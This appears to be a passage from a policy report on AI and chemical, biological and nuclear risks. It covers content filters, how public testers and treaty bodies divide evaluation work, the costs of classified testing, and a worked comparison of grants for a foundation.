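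The partnership also shows how fragile such arrangements can be. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The dispute was about safeguards on military use, not the nuclear filter, but *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed out that it could affect the nuclear work too. A government that refuses to buy a company's product still has good reason to test it for danger, so any future ban should explicitly allow safety testing to continue.

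### A filter for an ability that nobody has shown

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear systems safety, criticised the project in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if the NNSA tested a model that had never trained on secret nuclear material, a reassuring result might mean only that the model lacked the relevant data, and would not show that the testers had asked the right questions. A filter built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would therefore be inadequate, she said, and announcing it would encourage people to believe in unproven abilities. She also objected to giving largely unregulated companies access to sensitive government information.

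Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is building protections against future risks, and that the classifier is an example.

The published figures measure how well the filter recognises dangerous questions, so they provide no evidence that Claude's answers would have helped anyone. Nor is the filter's existence evidence that nuclear uplift is high. But a developer doesn't need proof of danger to justify an inexpensive precaution, and models have improved a great deal since the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet. Khlaaf's objection would be much stronger against an expensive programme, or against a filter that blocked many engineers and students.

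### Ten thousand false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a company handles 10 million conversations, ten of them dangerous. Its filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The filter will catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99.9 percent of its alarms will be false.

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the review takes more than 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 percent would catch fewer than 0.5 additional conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would save about 750 of those hours.

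A second automated step, like Anthropic's summaries, can remove most of this work. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones, staff have about 100 false alarms and eight or nine true ones left to read, which takes roughly nine hours. However, the whole system then catches about 86 percent of the dangerous conversations instead of 95 percent.

The staff time needed to cover another domain depends mainly on how many harmless conversations the filter flags, and very little on the number of attackers. If a second domain had only one dangerous conversation in the same 10 million, a filter with the same error rates would still produce 10,000 false alarms, and staff would spend ten times as long per true alarm as in the first domain. Covering the second domain could still be worthwhile if its one attacker might kill far more people.

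Some domains are also easier to filter than others. People ask about cleaning products, pesticides and chemistry homework far more often than about reactors, so a chemical filter has more harmless conversations to flag by mistake. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear matters and one in 50 on chemistry, and each filter wrongly flags 3.6 percent of the harmless conversations on its own subject and no others. In 10 million conversations, the nuclear filter would raise about 360 false alarms and the chemical filter about 7,200.

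A nuclear filter may be worthwhile even if the risk is small, as long as a government supplies the knowledge it needs. A chemical filter probably costs more to run, so public-sector experts could help most by making it more precise.

### How the three public testers divide their work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the easiest safety institute to study. It has more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry assistance, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, but not nuclear or radiological weapons.

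AISI's blog has a "Chem-Bio" label but no nuclear one, and both posts it published under that label in October 2026 were about biology. In one, AISI found that removing dangerous data from the training of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive further training. In the other, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools would be less effective.

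Publications are a poor measure of how much work an institute does on each risk, because it has good reason to keep weapons results private. In 2026 AISI published separate cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but its blog has no comparable posts on those models' chemical or biological abilities. Nuclear work could also go unpublished. Britain has its own nuclear weapons laboratory and has exchanged nuclear secrets with the United States under a treaty since 1958, so it could run classified tests without AISI mentioning them.

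The United States divides the work partly according to whether it is classified. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It did not list nuclear weapons, which makes sense if the National Nuclear Security Administration tests for nuclear risks in classified settings. A taskforce set up in November 2024 to connect the institute with the defence, energy and homeland security departments did have nuclear and radiological security in its remit.

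This division is sensible, but it can leave chemistry formally assigned to an institution that doesn't work on it in practice. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, their published reports covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not chemistry.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, treats CBRN as a single risk. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. One of the six contracts covered all four kinds of weapon, while cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation each had a separate contract. The office has reported more than 125 staff, but their work also includes areas such as innovation policy and robotics. Testing AI models for nuclear risks is especially hard for the office because the secrets belong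 to national governments and France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. The office could ask France to run a classified test and report the result, or rely on developers' unclassified tests.

Some government testing serves several domains at once. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked successive versions of the company's filters, before and after release. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, internal documents and the filters' scores. One weakness they found led the company to redesign the system instead of patching it. A general way around a filter may work for chemical questions as well as biological ones, so institutes should probably do this shared testing first.

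### What the international reports cover

Governments without their own testers often rely on international assessments, which also have gaps. The broadest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on malicious use has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological risks.

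Most of the evidence in that section concerns biological risks. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3 percent of which had any safeguards. They have less evidence on chemical risks and acknowledge that developers have paid less attention to testing for them.

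One reason better evidence is hard to get is that a realistic trial of whether AI helps people make a chemical or biological weapon could break national security laws or the treaties that ban those weapons. Researchers therefore test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Data on how states use AI is also often secret. Ministers should not take the absence of nuclear weapons from the report to mean that the experts ranked them last.

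At an expert meeting in California in April 2026, more than 100 people from governments, national laboratories, universities and AI companies discussed nuclear and biological weapons, but chemical weapons were outside the meeting's scope. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which describes the meeting, argues that companies may be the first to notice a new ability, while weapons experts have to judge whether it is dangerous. The paper calls for a standing forum where the two groups can decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny. Such a forum would be a good place to divide the four domains among countries, provided that it covered them all.

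The OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, has produced the main international study of AI and chemistry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study's 15 experts, from 14 countries, met throughout 2025. They found that AI is already speeding up the design of new molecules and the planning of how to make them. They also found that some suppliers of this software do little or nothing to check who is using it.

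They were also concerned about automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet. One study had identified at least 15 of them. These customers may never buy chemicals or touch equipment, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. Logins, job requests and patterns of use may become more important evidence.

The group made 16 recommendations, many of them about the OPCW's own use of AI. It wants an AI system to help process countries' declarations, because nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries that submit them use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff have to enter the data manually. It also says the OPCW should hire data scientists and software engineers. Its other recommendations include keeping a list of companies that sell chemical design software, building partnerships with AI developers and drawing up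 indicators of misuse that national authorities could look for.

osint4cbrne presents the OPCW report as the first treaty-level acknowledgement that using biology tests to judge chemical risk has a cost. The criticism of those tests may be right, but the report's summary and recommendations contain no such statement. Nor did the group recommend that the OPCW test general-purpose models before their release.

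### Who should own chemistry

Chemical risks could easily end up with no institution clearly responsible for them. Developers test for them less than for biological risks, the institutes usually combine the two, and the OPCW is only beginning to build its AI expertise.

The OPCW has the strongest claim to international authority and works with a network of national laboratories qualified to analyse chemical weapons samples. But its 193 members include governments that others suspect of keeping or using such weapons, and it would be dangerous to give them a detailed account of where a model helps most. An international body would probably also struggle to finish testing a model before its launch.

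A national safety institute is better placed than a company to test models for chemical risks if it works with a defence laboratory that may lawfully handle chemical weapons. The institute would contribute access to the models and skill in testing them. The laboratory's chemists could judge whether a model's answer would work in practice and safely repeat the critical steps, which a company can't do with a banned nerve agent. Much of chemistry is public, so the institute could still share many of its methods with developers.

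A safety institute should make one person responsible for chemistry and report chemistry results separately from biology results. Otherwise, as urgent biological work grows, a "chem-bio" team can spend all its time on biology without anyone deciding that it should.

The OPCW could supply for chemical filters what the NNSA supplied for the nuclear filter. Its experts recommend misuse indicators for national authorities, and a version for developers could help them make chemical filters more precise. The OPCW could also help with a gap that osint4cbrne identifies, which is that no existing chemical test checks whether a model can help an analyst find signs of a secret weapons programme in trade records and satellite images.

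The next table gives one reasonable division for a country with its own safety institute and nuclear weapons laboratories.

| Domain | Public lead | What the public body should do first | What it can leave mostly to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Weapons laboratory | Classified tests of help to states and small groups; indicators for filters | Running the filter and short unclassified tests |
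| Chemical | Safety institute with a defence chemistry laboratory | Separate ability tests; judging whether answers would work | Routine knowledge tests |
| Biological | Safety institute | Checking developers' filters and their claims about expert-level help | Most routine ability tests |
| Radiological | Nuclear security agency | Warning developers about thefts and new methods | Short planning tests |

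A country without nuclear weapons laboratories would do better to focus on chemistry, biology and filters, and to ask an ally to summarize its nuclear findings. A small institute might cover only one domain if it knew others had agreed to cover the rest.

### What secrecy costs

Having a weapons laboratory test AI models for nuclear risk solves the problem of access, but it makes the results hard for anyone else to check. If officials announce that nuclear uplift is low, outsiders may not know whether the tests used a model without safeguards, or whether they considered uplift to a government programme or only to a small group. Khlaaf's objection is hard to settle for the same reason.

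Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives substantial help with nuclear weapons, and a secret test finds no such help. If the funder knows the test is right nine times out of ten, the estimate should fall to about 3 percent. If the funder also sees a 30 percent chance that the testers studied the wrong kind of attacker and would have found nothing regardless, it should fall only to about 9 percent. Because the test is secret, the funder can't check which attacker the testers studied, and is left with about three times as much doubt even if they made no error.

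Agencies and companies may also have reasons to present a secret result in a particular way. An agency can use an alarming finding to ask for money, and a company can use a reassuring one to sell its product. Outsiders may therefore want a second opinion even when the agency or company is honest.

In June 2026, a US executive order set up classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to decide which models the government should see before release. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that combining these roles leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes.

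Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. The same arrangement would suit nuclear testing, with one laboratory running the test and a separate group of experts with security clearances reviewing it. The review would take time and occupy some of the few people who can run tests, so it makes most sense for results that could change how a government divides its effort.

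A government can also publish a good deal without revealing any weapon secrets:

- the model it tested and the date
- whether the model's safeguards were on
- whether it considered small groups, states or both
- a broad result, such as "no meaningful help", "some help" or "serious help"
- whether independent reviewers agreed

Even a broad result could help an attacker choose which model to try, so the government might delay publishing it until the developer has strengthened the model's protections.

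*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories agree on a public scale of hazard levels with defence, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would require certain safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories. The proposal puts all weapons of mass destruction under one heading, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control, so the agencies would still have to set separate levels for each kind of weapon. With separate levels, outsiders could see whether a model ranked higher for chemical than for nuclear risk, even without seeing every test behind the ranking.

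## How funders can compare the domains

A foundation can pay for a lobbyist, a laboratory or a secure reading room, so it is freer than a developer or a safety institute to support areas where effort is scarce. Finding those areas takes some work because published budgets mix inspectors' salaries with vaccine research, computing credits and arms-control seminars, and most of that money funds different work from what a new grant would support. The funder has to count the existing money, exclude what funds different work, estimate what the grant would change, and ask whether someone else would pay for the same work anyway.

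### Counting the existing money

The budgets of treaty bodies are the easiest place to start. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. This includes €171.4 million for verification, which covers inspections, and €42.8 million for nuclear safety and security, which includes reactor safety and protection against theft. The chemical treaty body, the OPCW, has far less. Its budget decision (2025) allows €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and €82.0 million for 2027.

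The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five staff and an intern. In 2020, when the unit had four staff, the philosopher Toby Ord put the treaty's yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The treaty's budget is probably somewhat higher now. Some governments also give money outside the budget. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* records a project worth 4.5 million dollars over about three years to help countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific join the treaty and carry it out.

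Among private donors the order is reversed. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* reproduces totals from a database of peace and security grants. Nuclear grants rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021. These figures are old, and totals for the latest year often rise as late reports arrive, so they indicate the field's size better than its trend. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that its biosecurity team alone expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026. Sentinel Bio's grants add to that.

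Chemical weapons hardly feature in this kind of giving. Coefficient Giving's call covers biology, and the OpenAI Foundation's four areas of work on AI risks, described below, don't include chemistry. A funder interested in chemical risks will find governments, the OPCW and a few researchers, but no large donor to join.

AI companies became important funders of biological defence in 2026, though much of what they give isn't cash. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory with up to £300 million in support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Credits can't pay biologists' salaries, and the announcement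 gave no period for the public money, so the total can't go into a table of yearly spending.

The OpenAI Foundation gives cash grants. Zaremba said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI risks. The programme's four areas are biology, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Its largest known biological grant is $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens and tests AI models. OpenAI itself led a $15 million investment round in a biodefence start-up, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025), but an investor expects a return and will choose different projects from a donor. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes more than 15 partnerships but doesn't give their cost.

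### Money that does a different job

Some of these totals are much smaller once unrelated spending is excluded. Anthropic describes its $200 million commitment with the Gates Foundation as a four-year programme for global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, partly in credits. It may save many lives, but hardly any of it would reduce biological risks such as someone ordering dangerous DNA.

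The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a billion pounds of spending that strengthens Britain against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. This spending affects how much harm an attack would do, but the centres don't test chatbots.

The same sorting changes the nuclear picture most. The IAEA's verification budget is more than six times the 2021 figure for nuclear philanthropy, not counting national spending on guards and laboratories. But an inspector can't campaign against a member state's policy, and a government physicist can't easily tell a legislature that a weapons programme is a mistake. People outside government who campaign and criticise in this way depend largely on foundations.

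Civil society groups working on nuclear issues have lost their largest supporter. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would end its nuclear grants after more than 40 years. It estimated that it had supplied about 45 percent of these groups' philanthropic funding, which would be roughly $15 million of the 2020 total. It made final "capstone" grants to ease the transition. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that the largest share of these grants so far, $9.2 million, went to six partnerships for dialogue on nuclear issues.

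The campaign group ICAN found that US companies significantly involved in making nuclear weapons spent $134 million on lobbying in 2025, as reported in NationofChange's *Nuclear powers spend record billions on weapons while hunger and climate needs* (2026). That is about five times the 2021 philanthropic total, though some of the lobbying will have been about the companies' other business.

A budget line called "nuclear" can cover two different AI problems. One is a model that helps someone build a weapon. The other is AI in the command systems or crisis decisions of countries that already have nuclear weapons, where a false warning or hasty advice could start a war. The second could kill far more people. Talks between nuclear powers might reduce that risk but would do little about the first problem. Most of MacArthur's dialogue grants probably address the second. A funder should check which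 problem a proposal addresses before counting its budget toward either.

### What the grant would change

SecureBio's grant is a useful model because it specifies results that an outsider can check. SecureBio plans to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from fourteen days to three, expand its nasal-swab programme to three more cities, and pay outside consultants to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. If an outbreak doubled every four days, finding it eleven days sooner would mean about a seventh as many infections at detection. The benefit depends on health officials acting on the warning.

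Coefficient Giving wants evaluations of AI models to be "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". A funder of chemical evaluations should therefore find a developer or safety institute that has agreed to look at the results and, preferably, has said how it would respond to a bad one.

Some research is worth funding because it would improve later grants. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a study of whether AI models' test scores track real laboratory ability. If they don't, funders may have been paying for the wrong tests. The $3.4 million award also gives a rough price for a serious independent project, and $10 million would pay for almost three.

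### Whether someone else would pay

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, faced this question after MacArthur's announcement. Its *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* roughly estimates the expected shortfall at more than $7 million, after allowing for the capstone grants and a new funder, Longview Philanthropy. Before deciding whether to fill the gap, Founders Pledge funded a study of who was paying for what. If the study found that no important project was in danger, donors could spend the $7 million elsewhere. A 30 percent chance of that finding would free $2.1 million on average, which easily justifies a small grant if the donors have a better use for the money.

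The value a smaller donor adds can vary within a domain. Coefficient Giving lists DNA synthesis screening among its priorities, so a good screening proposal has an obvious funder to approach. Coefficient Giving is much less likely to fund genetic early-warning systems, rapid diagnostics or ultraviolet air disinfection, which it places outside its core priorities. A smaller donor might add more in those areas, although the OpenAI Foundation has since moved into early warning.

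Some money also comes with a conflict of interest. SecureBio both tests OpenAI's models and works on detecting pathogens, so it keeps the two teams' leadership and budgets separate, and the OpenAI Foundation's grant can pay only for detection. In its June 2026 proposal for legislators, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Until such funding exists, a foundation with no stake in an AI company can offer chemical evaluators independence that a developer can't, even if the developer is willing to pay.

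### Why funders chose differently

Coefficient Giving bases its case for biology on the worst outcomes. It thinks some of the biggest risks to humanity may come from viruses engineered with AI, or from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Much of what it wants to fund, such as mask stockpiles and ways to clean air, would help if prevention failed. Because these measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, the case depends less on estimates of uplift.

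In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who is now a managing director there, put numbers on a related argument. Their article, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assumed that spending $250 billion over a century would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its value. The 1 percent is a guess. If it is right and the risk is 2 percent, the spending prevents 1.6 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, at about $156,000 each. If the calculation instead covers ten billion people living for another million years, the cost falls to around 12 cents per year of life. Nearly all of the difference comes from how much future generations count.

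Longview came to nuclear weapons largely because other donors were leaving. It argues that nuclear war would be catastrophic, that few foundations work on it, and that a little well-placed research can influence a great deal of government spending. It has also tried to bring in other donors, and Ploughshares' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists a Longview summit on nuclear weapons philanthropy that October. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the nuclear field had accomplished more with less money than people working on any other problem of comparable difficulty. Krepon was not a neutral judge, since his own centre relied on grants for nuclear work, but his argument explains why a small withdrawal of funding can matter so much.

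Founders Pledge has also looked for gaps within the nuclear field. In 2023 its researcher Christian Ruhl argued that donors should pay more attention to limiting a nuclear war after the first weapon is used, because most of them focus on preventing that first use. All of this mainly concerns war between states that already have nuclear weapons, so a funder worried about AI-assisted weapon-building can look for gaps in the same way but can't rely on the same conclusion.

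### Ten million dollars and three proposals

A foundation with $10 million might receive three proposals. One would improve DNA-order screening by testing suppliers and campaigning for a law that covers private buyers. Another would pay independent chemists to evaluate AI models. The third would set up a group with security clearances to test models for nuclear risk.

The first thing to settle is how much money already does each job:

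- **Screening:** assume that 15 percent of Coefficient Giving's $100 million goes to it, and that Sentinel Bio and others add $5 million, for a total of $20 million.
- **Chemistry:** The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the US testing body, CAISI, would receive about $10 million this year. Assume that a tenth of it goes to chemistry and that the better-funded British institute spends another $1 million, for a total of $2 million.
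- **Nuclear:** the US government doesn't publish what its nuclear testing of AI models costs, so the $5 million here is a guess.

The death figures in the table come from the invented numbers used earlier. The biological and nuclear figures are the midpoints of the ranges for what AI adds, and the chemical figure is based on the assumption that AI doubles the yearly toll from small groups. The calculation also assumes that each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of the harm in every domain.

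| | DNA screening | Chemical evaluations | Nuclear testing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing money for the same job | $20 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Doublings that $10 million buys | 0.58 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Deaths a year that AI adds | 6,300 | 9 | 75 |
| Chance that the grant makes the difference | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Expected deaths prevented a year | 18 | 0.9 | 3 |

The chance that the grant makes the difference is low for screening because other donors would probably pay for a good proposal. For the nuclear group, the chance reflects the need for security clearances. A foundation can't grant these, so the group needs a government agency to sponsor it, and an agency that wanted the work badly enough might pay for it itself.

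Even with a 90 percent discount, screening does six times as well as the nuclear group. But this result depends heavily on how much AI adds to biological risk. If AI raises that risk by less than about 50 percent, instead of the 315 percent assumed in the table, the nuclear group does better. The laboratory trial described earlier suggested an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent for the models of mid-2025, so this is the assumption to check first. A study on the scale of Hewlett's would cost about a third of the grant.

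Uncertainty about the range for biology matters less to a foundation that cares about all biological attacks, whether or not AI helps, because screening also stops people who never used a model. Screening stays ahead even at the bottom of that range once the estimate includes the invented 2,000 deaths a year expected without AI.

The nuclear figure still depends on the assumed 1 percent chance that a government would eventually use its weapon. If that chance were above about 9 percent, the nuclear group would prevent more deaths than screening. At 10 percent, the group would prevent 21 deaths a year. Splitting the money almost evenly between the two would prevent 23, if a half-sized group could do useful work.

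AI would have to add about 180 chemical deaths a year for chemistry to rank level with screening. That is equivalent to one extra attack on the scale of Halabja every eighteen years. The figure of nine leaves out governments, which have carried out the deadliest chemical attacks. A funder who thinks AI could plausibly add that many deaths through state programmes should rank chemistry much higher.

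The table's estimate for screening may also be too low, because it assumes the grant does no good whenever another donor would have paid. That donor would then have $10 million to spend on something else. If that money did a fifth as much good as screening, the screening grant would prevent about 52 deaths a year instead of 18, and the chance of a government using its weapon would have to reach about a quarter for nuclear testing to prevent as many. The foundation can send the proposal to Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio and ask whether they would fund it and what they would otherwise do with the money.
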